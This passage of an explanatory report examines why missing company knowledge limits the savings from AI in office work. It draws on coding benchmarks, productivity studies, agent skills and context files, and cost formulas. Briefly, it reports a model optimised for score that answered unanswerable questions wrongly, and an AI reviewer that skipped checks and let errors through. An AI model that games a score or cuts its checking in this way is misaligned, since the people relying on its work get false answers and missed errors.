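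Passing automated tests also doesn't show that a change meets a project's unwritten standards. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

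Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unlike human programmers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of these problems.

Even an incomplete test saves work, because the maintainers do not have to read changes that fail it. The refund manager has no automatic way to discard bad decisions, and would have to read every decision to get the same assurance.

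### From faster coding to finished software

Early laboratory trials gave programmers tasks well suited to a model. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), participants wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible and could see the tests it had to pass. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, finished 56% faster. The task required no knowledge of an existing program, a company or its customers.

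Later research found smaller benefits in more realistic settings. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 results from 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025. It expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

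| Setting | Number of studies | Hedges' g | Share of unassisted programmers whom the average assisted one outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Company | 3 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Public open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 | 50% |

The conversion in the last column assumes that productivity follows a bell curve. The effects in companies and open-source projects were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Maier and colleagues note that laboratory tasks are usually shorter and more structured, and require less familiarity with existing code. This is consistent with the view that models help most when the task is clear and needs little private information. But real projects also involve more coordination and quality control, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. It is also weak evidence about current tools, because it includes only three company studies, mostly from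 before capable coding agents.

More recent company data show a larger effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. Average monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

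The main estimate attributes a smaller increase, 1.46 times, to developers' use of AI. It excludes changes that affected everyone in the same month. Developers chose when and how much to use the tools, so the exact effect is uncertain. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but high productivity may partly cause heavy use.

The benefit also varied with the age of the code. Developers who started using AI increased their output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. Older code may depend more on knowledge that nobody wrote down, as the developers in the METR trial reported. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the two influences.

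Checking became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not collapse, although they could only reverse mistakes that somebody noticed. Few other departments could hand so much checking to software in less than a year.

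The company was also unusually favourable to AI. It set no limit on spending, and the monthly cost of its main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the industry.

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer and colleagues studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, made 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects but produced only 30% more software releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

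The researchers explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this means. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. Finished output is then:

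Y = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because the people at the next stage have no more time than before. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve such bottlenecks. Their data leave out most of the software that companies write for internal use, so the 30% figure may not apply to it.

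AI laboratories may be seeing larger gains. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) of METR calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

These studies measure different things, but together they suggest that recent tools have helped programming substantially, though less than the volume of code implies. Even with tests and repositories, people have to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough.

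### Whether office work can acquire such examples

Much office work has no test that a developer could reuse. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common uses of OpenAI's product for large organisations are writing, communication and information synthesis. A program can check whether a report contains a required figure, but it cannot easily judge whether the report would help a manager make a decision.

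One solution is to pay experts to create tasks and judge the results, as OpenAI does for its GDPval test. Experts write the tasks privately, so models are less likely to have seen them in training, and trained reviewers grade the work as a whole. OpenAI describes the method as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

The expense of human review matters more for training than for an exam, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Suppose a developer has 1,000 office tasks, a model makes eight attempts at each, and a reviewer needs 30 minutes per attempt. One round would take 4,000 hours of reviewing, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A second language model could grade the attempts against an expert's checklist at much lower cost, but the model being trained would then learn to produce whatever scores well, including answers the grader wrongly rewards.

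A model could also practise in an artificial company. The simulated firms in earlier tests have right answers because researchers decided in advance which documents were true and what each task required, so rewards could be automatic. The model might learn useful habits, such as searching again after a poor result or asking about a missing approval limit, but it could not learn that a particular shop's limit is $200.

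Existing test scores do not show how far language models' office work lags behind their coding. The best model listed for HANDBOOK.md, which tests whether models follow corporate policies, scored 52.3%, while the best models on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, scored 80.3%. But the designers of each test chose its difficulty, and many of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

A company can also turn its own work into examples. For each refund, the shop would need to save the request, the documents in force that day, the decision, the reason for it and any later correction. This would be easiest for frequent decisions with clear results. The benefit would mostly stay inside the shop, because few firms would want to share customer records. Public code is already shared, so a bug fix in one project can become training data for models that thousands of other companies use.

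## What happens when the missing information is supplied

If missing information causes a model's failures, supplying it should remove them. A company can repair its documents, write down what its staff know, give agents written procedures, specify tasks better, or hire engineers to help with this work. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but mainly with artificial documents, simulated employees and public code. The only evidence from real companies is a survey at Yahoo and news reports of heavy hiring of such engineers.

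### Repairing documents

*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests software that checks each new passage against similar ones in other files. If a language model finds a conflict, the software holds back the new passage until a person chooses to keep the old one, keep the new one, write a replacement, or keep both with a tag that marks the disagreement as deliberate.

The researchers assembled 100 short documents and made a revised version of each, with false answers in two of its five passages. The table shows results for the 200 questions about those passages.

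| Document collection | False passage reached the model | Correct answers | Answers containing the false fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original versions only | 0% | 66.5% | 0% |
| Both versions, no check | 85.0% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Both versions, after the check | 18.0% | 63.5% | 0.5% |

The check kept most false passages from reaching the model, but correct answers rose by only 2.5 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Even removing every false passage would have added only 5.5 points. With another method of ranking the passages, the contradictions did more damage, lowering accuracy from 62.5% to 51.0%, and the check raised it to 56.5%. The model seldom repeated a false fact and more often declined to answer. Many of the false facts were implausible, so the experiment probably understates the harm from a believable old page.

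The check also needs human work. The 860 uploaded passages produced 173 requests for a decision, seven of which were false alarms. At five minutes each, the decisions would take about 14 hours. A real collection would probably contain fewer contradictions, but each might take longer to resolve. The experiment used a program as the reviewer, and it always chose the right version, whereas a clerk who sees two refund limits may have to ask the manager.

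The software missed about a fifth of the conflicts among the pairs it compared. It typically missed passages that were identical except for one name or number, because the model detected the difference but treated it as unimportant. The shop's 14-day and 30-day pages could differ in this way. The check also runs only when someone adds a file, so if a rule changes and nobody writes it down, the old page stays in place.

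### Asking staff what they know

An agent could interview employees to find rules that nobody wrote down, which repairing existing pages does not supply. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, simulated such interviews, in which the agent had to describe a database table. It started with the names of the table and its columns and the company's organisation chart. It questioned an employee near the bottom of the hierarchy, updated its description, scored it and decided whether to keep questioning that employee or try someone else. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent went to that colleague next.

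The researchers ran 864 simulations in invented companies with 20 to 200 employees and reported "full-knowledge recall" in 94.9% of them, which means only that the final description mentioned every column. The agent had the column names from the start, so a description could pass without explaining what any column meant. A language model rated the descriptions 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence. They scored 0.17 out of 1 for overlap with the original wording, although a good paraphrase would also lose points on that measure.

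The employees in the simulation were also language models. Each received a written summary of what it knew, so none of the knowledge was tacit in Polanyi's sense. Real employees may be less able or less willing to answer. Even though the simulated employees cooperated, the agent made an average of 36 contacts to describe one table in a company of 200. Zuin and colleagues work at Kunumi, which has begun trying the agent on its own staff. They mention better documentation there but give no figures.

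Li and Zhao propose a more structured method that uses failures to find missing exceptions. Applied to the shop, it would work like this:

1. The manager states a rule: refuse requests made more than 30 days after purchase.
2. The manager says when the rule works, which is when the parcel arrives promptly.
3. The manager recalls a case in which it failed, such as the lamp that took two weeks to arrive.
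4. Comparing the cases shows that delivery time made the difference, so the assistant must find out when a parcel arrived before it refuses a late request.
5. The shop applies the revised rule and watches for results that it cannot explain.

The method also specifies when the assistant should involve a person. If told to pass on "complex cases", the assistant has to decide what is complex, but it can easily follow an instruction to pass on late requests with no delivery date.

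Li and Zhao also show how to estimate how much is still missing. If each request has a probability p of revealing a new kind of exception, the chance that T requests in a row reveal none is (1 − p)^T. After 100 requests with no new exceptions, the shop can be 95% confident that p is below about 3%. That still allows up to about 300 unrecorded exceptions in 10,000 requests. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent and typical, and that staff report failures. If staff stop reporting them, the rules will appear complete when they are not. The paper does not test the method, so it gives no evidence of how many exceptions real interviews would uncover or how long the interviews would take.

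### Written procedures for agents

Once staff have described a procedure, a company can package it as a *skill*. This is a folder of instructions for one type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. The harness lists the available skills, and the agent opens those that seem relevant.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without skills that human contributors had selected. Programs checked the results. Across 18 pairings of model and harness, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

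Success rose from 40.5% to 53.0% on the 14 office tasks and almost as much, from 37.6% to 49.2%, on the 16 software tasks. If a lack of written procedures held back office work far more than programming, the office gain should have been clearly larger. However, the samples are small, and the skills contained general expertise rather than one company's private rules.

The average gain is probably higher than most companies would see, because the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even in the final set, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of the skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked better.

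Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained about 20 points, while those with longer, comprehensive documentation gained only 0.7. The tasks differed between groups, so length may not be the only cause of the gap, but the result is a reason for companies not to give an agent the whole manual.

Agents could not replace the human contributors. When three of the pairings wrote their own skills before starting work, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found what they had written, and some followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task.

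Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the skills in SkillsBench match the tasks unrealistically well. The skills for a task about floods, for example, supplied the data source, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days. Li and colleagues had screened these skills for leaked solutions, so the two teams disagree about how much help a skill should give.

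To test more ordinary conditions, Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and made the right ones progressively harder to find. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks.

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% |
| The task's own skills, with the choice left to the agent | 51.2% |
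| The task's own skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the large collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% |
| A search of the large collection without them | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

More than three-quarters of the benefit disappeared even though the right skills were still in the collection. Two other models did slightly worse with general skills than with none, perhaps because they followed unhelpful instructions. Written procedures, like other internal documents, therefore help only if the agent finds and opens the right one. Agents recovered some of the loss by adapting the skills they found to the task. On a separate test of command-line work, searching for skills and adapting them raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

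The evidence from a real company is less exact. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 skills that give Yahoo's software engineers and their agents the company's procedures. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Self-reports like these can be badly wrong, as METR's early-2025 trial of programmers showed. Bakal works for Yahoo and devised the framework that the survey evaluates.

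### Instruction files in code repositories

Many programmers give agents background information in a single file, often named AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every task. It may describe the project's layout, tools and conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file. These files should help if missing project knowledge is a major cause of failure.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found little benefit from giving coding agents AGENTS.md-style files. They tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Files written by language models did not improve success and raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%. Files written by the projects' own developers did significantly better than the model-written ones, but they improved success by only 2.4% compared with having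 no file, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%.

The files changed the agents' behavior. The agents used one software tool an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also searched more files and ran more tests, which explains the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

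*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with two agents and 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect.

Khatri examined the near misses and found that one agent had built the required feature but introduced a bug, and another had chosen the wrong design for renewing a login. Nothing in the file would have prevented these mistakes. They were failures of general ability, which more documentation would not have fixed.

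The files sometimes saved time. One project's file included a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran that set less often and finished about 24% sooner, although this comparison covers only five tasks. Bakal cites another study in which such files cut running time by 28%.

These results do not transfer directly to offices. A repository already contains most of what an agent needs, so an extra file adds little. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the task descriptions for the less familiar projects, because many of the originals were too vague to test. That removed one gap that a file might have filled. A refund assistant cannot work out the exception for late parcels from the shop's other documents, so one sentence stating it could make a much larger difference.

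Both experiments also judged agents by whether their code passed tests. Neither measured whether a file stopped an agent from doing something forbidden, which may be the file's most useful function. Agents in AM-Bench usually obeyed limits stated in their instructions, but few projects seem to state them. A study that Bakal cites found that only 14.5% of 2,303 such files specified security or governance constraints.

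### Better task specifications

A company can also help its staff write clearer requests. General advice such as "give enough context" is of little use to a manager who does not know which details the assistant lacks. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) introduces a way to generate a checklist for each type of task. A checklist for refunds might include naming the authoritative policy page and stating the largest payment the assistant may make on its own.

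The method needs a set of vague requests with known correct answers. One language model plays the user. It is given the vague request, the correct answer and a draft checklist, and writes a fuller request without copying the answer. Another model tries to complete the task from that request alone. The software revises the checklist based on the results and repeats the process.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4.1-mini got right. The automatic optimisation column gives the better result from two existing programs, MIPROv2 and GEPA. These programs reword a model's instructions to raise its score but receive no new facts about the individual request.

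| Type of task | Vague request | Automatic optimisation | Simulated user, no checklist | Simulated user, checklist | Original full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam questions | 24.8 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 1.1 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 90.6 | 96.4 |
| Medical questions | 87.7 | 87.9 | 74.9 | 90.4 | 98.6 |
| Short programs | 33.9 | 37.8 | 49.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 |

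Giving the simulated user a checklist raised scores by 15.5 to 81.7 percentage points. On the medical questions, this comparison overstates the benefit because the simulated user without a checklist did worse than the original vague request. The checklist improved on the vague request by only 2.7 points there.

Automatic prompt optimisation left most of the gap because rewording a prompt cannot supply missing facts, and it could even do harm. On the word problems, GPT-4.1-mini originally declined to answer 94.6% of the time, which was sensible because the problems lacked necessary information. After optimisation with GEPA, it declined only 15.8% of the time but still answered just 1.2% of the problems correctly, so its share of wrong answers rose from about 4% to 83%.

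A serious reservation about the large gains from checklists is that the simulated user could see the right answer, which a real manager usually cannot. Richter and colleagues argue that the answer stands in for things a real user would know, and they rejected requests that copied too much of it, but some of it may still have leaked through. On the programming tasks, requests written with the checklist even beat the original full requests. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the originals, but leaked answers could have the same effect. They did not test the checklists with real users.

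The model can also use the checklist to ask for missing details. After ten turns of conversation, this raised success by about 33 points on the programming tasks and 14 points on the word problems. As in LHAW, an agent's questions can recover part of what a vague instruction leaves out. But a company needs solved examples to build the checklist, and many offices lack them.

### Engineers who work inside the customer's company

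AI developers increasingly send people to find and organise this information. A *forward-deployed engineer* is a software engineer who works inside a customer's organisation and builds a vendor's product into its systems (Rijo, 2026, *Forward-deployed engineer*). The role began at the data-analysis company Palantir. According to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025), Palantir had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers until 2016.

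Rijo cites data from the job site Indeed showing that postings for forward deployed engineers rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025. *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026) reports more than 7,300 US postings in the first nine months of 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) attributes the hiring to the industry's shift from building models to putting them to use.

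The investments are large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report on Ode, a firm Anthropic formed with the investment companies Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. Ode has about 160 engineers and is part of a $1.5 billion joint venture. OpenAI has a $4 billion venture with the investment firm TPG. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is spending $1 billion on an organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers.

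This spending suggests that access to a capable model is often not enough, and that vendors expect customers to need skilled labour too. Much of this work is specific to one customer. An engineer can reuse software and interview methods, but has to learn each company's refund exceptions from its own staff. Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year and needs three months to map and connect one process. Ten processes would cost $625,000, whether the company handles a thousand cases a year or a million. Small companies would therefore find this help hardest to afford.

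The hiring figures come from real companies, but they don't measure results or show how much of the work concerns missing information. Orosz describes the job as a mix of software engineering, platform engineering and sales, so an engineer may spend more time connecting old systems or winning more business than writing down what staff know.

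## How missing information reduces the savings from automation

Errors take time from a company even when they do no lasting harm, because staff have to look for them and redo the work. A simple formula gives the time saved on each task in minutes:

s = h − r − (1 − p)w − uL

- *s* is the time saved.
- *h* is the time a person needs to do the task without a model.
- *r* is the time a person spends checking the model's output.
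- *p* is the success rate, meaning the share of outputs that pass the check.
- *w* is the time a person needs to redo the task after an output fails the check.
- *u* is the share of tasks in which an error gets past the check.
- *L* is the time that such an error eventually costs, whoever has to deal with it.

The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as set-up and documentation, which a company has to subtract from the total.

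### The refund queue in minutes

Suppose a clerk at a hypothetical shop needs 20 minutes to decide a refund request, 5 minutes to check the assistant's decision, and 20 minutes to redo a bad one. If no errors get past the check and 90% of the decisions pass, the shop saves 20 − 5 − (0.1 × 20) = 13 minutes per request. If only half pass, it saves 5 minutes, and if only 25% pass, it saves no time.

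Now suppose the clerk has stopped trusting the wiki and looks up every rule again, so checking takes 10 minutes. The break-even success rate rises to 50%. The shop loses time to the bad documents even when the assistant is right, because the clerk can't tell it's right without checking.

Finally, suppose an error gets past the clerk in 2% of requests, and each error takes 300 minutes to fix. That reduces the average saving by another 6 minutes.

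| Checking time | Uncaught errors | Saved if 90% pass | Saved if 50% pass | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | None | 13 minutes | 5 minutes | 25% |
| 10 minutes | None | 8 minutes | 0 minutes | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 7 minutes | −1 minute | 55% |
| 10 minutes | 2% | 2 minutes | −6 minutes | 80% |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar calculation for 220 professional tasks. Experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and were recorded taking an average of 109 minutes to review a model's version. The calculation assumes that the expert would redo the whole task unless the model's version was better than a human professional's. GPT-4o's version was better in only 12.5% of comparisons, so using it would have slowed the expert to 0.87 times the normal speed. GPT-5's was better in 39% and would have made the expert 1.12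 times as fast.

That assumption is harsh, since reviewers rated many of GPT-5's losing outputs as acceptable. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a range instead. If fixing a failed output took no time, GPT-5 would have made the expert 3.56 times as fast, so the true speedup is between 1.12 and 3.56 times.

These models are old, and current ones would pass more often. But the upper limit depends almost entirely on the 109 minutes of review, so a better model would barely raise it. Similarly, if checking takes 10 of the original 20 minutes in the shop, even a perfect assistant can only double the clerk's speed.

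The GDPval calculation also leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes, and the benchmark's tasks exclude work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge or a company's own software. Such work may well take longer to review, because the reviewer has to find the missing information too.

### Checking time and uncaught errors

A company can always reduce *r* by checking less, but *u* will usually rise. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this rate, it looked up every figure and missed no errors. When Lijo instead told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. Using the times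 in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work.

The experiment involved one AI reviewer, so it doesn't show how people would behave. But a clerk could easily form the same kind of false impression. If the assistant handles ordinary refunds almost perfectly, the clerk may stop checking, even though the assistant mishandles every late parcel because nobody wrote down the exception.

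The clerk may also prefer to check less than the shop would like. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check. The worker does the checking, while the employer may bear more of the loss from a mistake. In the model, a small difference in workers' ability to spot errors can determine whether they check the AI's work or accept it unchecked, even if they judge the AI's reliability correctly.

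Lijo's mathematical model shows why a verifier can lower both *r* and *u*. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, finding one takes an average of 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and missing it adds 600 minutes. A worker who minimises total expected time will check each draft for about 12 minutes and miss errors in 0.85% of drafts. If a tool cuts the average search to 1 minute, the worker will check each draft for only 4 minutes and miss errors in 0.17% of drafts.

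In this model, a better AI would instead make the work faster without making it more accurate, because the worker would respond to the better drafts by checking less. If only 1% of drafts contained an error and searching still took 5 minutes, the worker would check for less than a minute and still miss errors in 0.85% of drafts. This result depends on the worker knowing the error rate and on the model's formula for how quickly people find errors.

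The shop could use a program to check refund deadlines. If it reduced checking from 5 minutes to 1 and uncaught errors from 2% to 0.2%, the saving at a 90% success rate would rise from 7 minutes to 16.4. However, the program can only apply the rules it has. If it counts 30 days from purchase and lacks the exception for late parcels, it will save checking time but approve the assistant's wrong refusals of refunds for those parcels.

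### When better documents pay for themselves

Suppose the shop can raise the success rate from 50% to 90% by repairing its documents. Each request then needs an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 fewer minutes of rework. Suppose also that the repairs take 600 hours, including interviewing staff and approving new pages.

With 10,000 requests a year, the shop saves about 1,333 hours in the first year, more than twice the time it spent. With 1,000 requests a year, it saves about 133 hours a year and needs four and a half years to recover the time it spent, assuming the documents stay correct without further work. If keeping them up to date takes 100 hours a year, the shop saves only 33 hours a year at that volume and needs 18 years.

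The break-even point for a single year is 4,500 requests. It would be lower if the clerk also came to trust the documents and spent less time checking. If checking time fell from 10 minutes to 5 while the success rate rose from 50% to 90%, each request would save 13 minutes instead of none, and the repair would break even after about 2,800 requests.

The savings from automation depend as much on the variety of cases as on their number. A company might handle 10,000 cases a year of ten types, each with its own rules. If documenting each type takes 600 hours, the company spends 6,000 hours to save 1,333 hours a year. This is a reason to automate uniform, high-volume work first, since one set of documents and one careful instruction can cover thousands of similar cases. A manager who writes a new instruction for every task repeats the writing each time. In the refund example, two extra minutes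 of writing per task would have to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points to break even.

A company with high volume can also find out sooner when it can stop checking outputs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of outputs contain an error, it needs to check about 300 in a row without finding one. A shop with 10,000 requests a year receives that many in less than two weeks. A department that writes 20 contracts a year would need 15 years, and by then both the model and the rules would have changed.

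Large companies can spread fixed costs over more repeated work. Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, were larger than those that had not. The adopters also spent more on research and on overheads such as sales and administration. This fits the fixed-cost argument, but large companies may adopt such products for many other reasons.

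### Work with many steps

To handle a refund, the assistant may have to identify the customer, find the order, look up the delivery date, choose the right policy and calculate the deadline. If a task has ten such steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of cases. In the refund example, with 5 minutes of checking and no uncaught errors, that leaves a saving of 7 minutes. Raising each step's success rate to 99% would raise the overall rate to 90% and nearly double the saving, to about 13 minutes.

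The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them along the way, but both assumptions may be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the effect of dependence with two steps that each succeed half the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed in a quarter of cases. If they always succeed or fail together, both succeed in half of cases, and if one succeeds only when the other fails, they never both succeed. In a company, one outdated page can cause errors in several steps of the same request. The failures are then concentrated in fewer requests, so more requests finish without any error than the calculation predicts.

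Repairs also help. If the agent or a clerk fixes half of the errors at each step, the effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the rate for all ten steps rises from 60% to 78%. But an unrepaired error can make the next one more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

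*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs in simulated business software and found that the simple formula was too pessimistic. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 61% of chains of 20 subtasks, or 74% excluding chains that no model passed. The success rate on the long chains was 33 percentage points higher than the subtask results predicted. Part of the gap may come from the test's design, since an agent could often complete a chain of 20 without doing every subtask. In 77% of the failed runs on chains that at least one model passed, the agent had done the work correctly but delivered the wrong final answer, so an accumulation of small errors was not the main weakness.

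The philosopher Toby Ord proposed another version of the simple formula in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute that the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing tasks of different lengths can't show whether it does, because the average risk would also appear to fall if some tasks were harder and failed early.

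### Why one weak step matters so much

Economists have studied this kind of multiplication since before language models existed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one type, its O-rings, malfunctioned. In Kremer's theory, a product requires *n* tasks. Each worker has a quality *q*, the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out capital, expected output is:

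Y = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

where *B* is the output per worker when everyone works perfectly. The theory assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one step is worth more when the others are already good. Suppose one step of a ten-step task succeeds half the time because its policy page is wrong, and correcting the page raises that to 95%. If the other nine steps each succeed 99% of the time, the correction raises the whole task's success rate by 41 percentage points. If they each succeed 80% of the time, it adds only 6 points. A company that repairs one page in a badly documented process may see little benefit and wrongly conclude that documents don't matter.

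Kremer also describes a version in which workers can spot a mistake before anyone does more work on the product. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Similarly, checking early that the delivery date is present would keep the refund assistant from wasting the later steps.

The saving formula can understate the benefit of automation because it gives every minute the same value. Gans and Goldfarb assume in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker has a fixed amount of time and spreads it over the tasks machines have not taken over. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation. If the negotiation was the weak step, the whole job may improve by more than the scheduling time was worth.

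### Chains of steps with one check

A company does not have to check every step separately. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study what happens when an AI carries out several consecutive steps and a person checks only the last. They call this a *chain*. If checking takes *t* minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities *q₁* to *qₙ*, the expected human time is:

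t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The following estimates assume that steps fail independently, that the AI repeats the whole chain until the result is right, that the person always recognises a wrong result, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time and each check takes 5 minutes, a person who checks only the final result spends an average of 8.4 minutes checking. Checking each step separately would take about 53 minutes.

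A chain can make it worthwhile to give the AI even a step it does badly. In one of the paper's examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes, and the AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the company decided about each step separately, a person would do the first two and the AI the third, which would take 35.4 minutes in total. Giving the AI all three steps, with one 4-minute check per attempt, takes 15.6 minutes, even though the AI needs about four attempts on average.

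Missing information undermines this result because it can make the assistant fail in the same way every time. Suppose the assistant gets 70% of requests right on the first attempt. If its failures are random, it will get 97% right within three attempts. If the other 30% depend on an exception that nobody has written down, more attempts will not raise the figure above 70%. A company that measures only first attempts cannot tell which situation it is in.

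The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The company hands the suitable steps to the AI if they are next to each other, because one check can cover both, but does everything by hand if the unsuitable steps separate them. A step that relies on one employee's memory could separate suitable steps in the same way, so documenting it might save more time than the step itself takes. The gains may also come in jumps, since an improvement can have little effect until it becomes worthwhile to give the AI a longer series of steps.

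To test the theory, the researchers combined lists of the tasks in US occupations with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. The tasks AI performed came in runs averaging 1.45 steps, longer than chance would produce but still short. A language model had put the tasks in order, so the researchers repeated the test on business processes that practitioners had documented, and found runs averaging 1.16 steps. In those processes, companies used AI less where the steps suited to it were scattered. The occupation data showed no clear effect of this kind.

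## What surveys of companies show about success and failure

Companies rarely publish how much time they save with language models, so most evidence about their results comes from surveys. In July 2025, a widely quoted report found that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. A survey later that year found that 80% got a measurable return from AI agents. The researchers counted different things as success, so these figures conflict less than they seem to.

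### Four meanings of success

Suppose the refund shop has 50 employees, and its assistant saves 13 minutes on each of 10,000 requests a year. Whether the shop counts as a success depends on the measure:

- *Use* means only that somebody at the company works with AI. The shop qualifies if one clerk asks a chatbot to polish an email.
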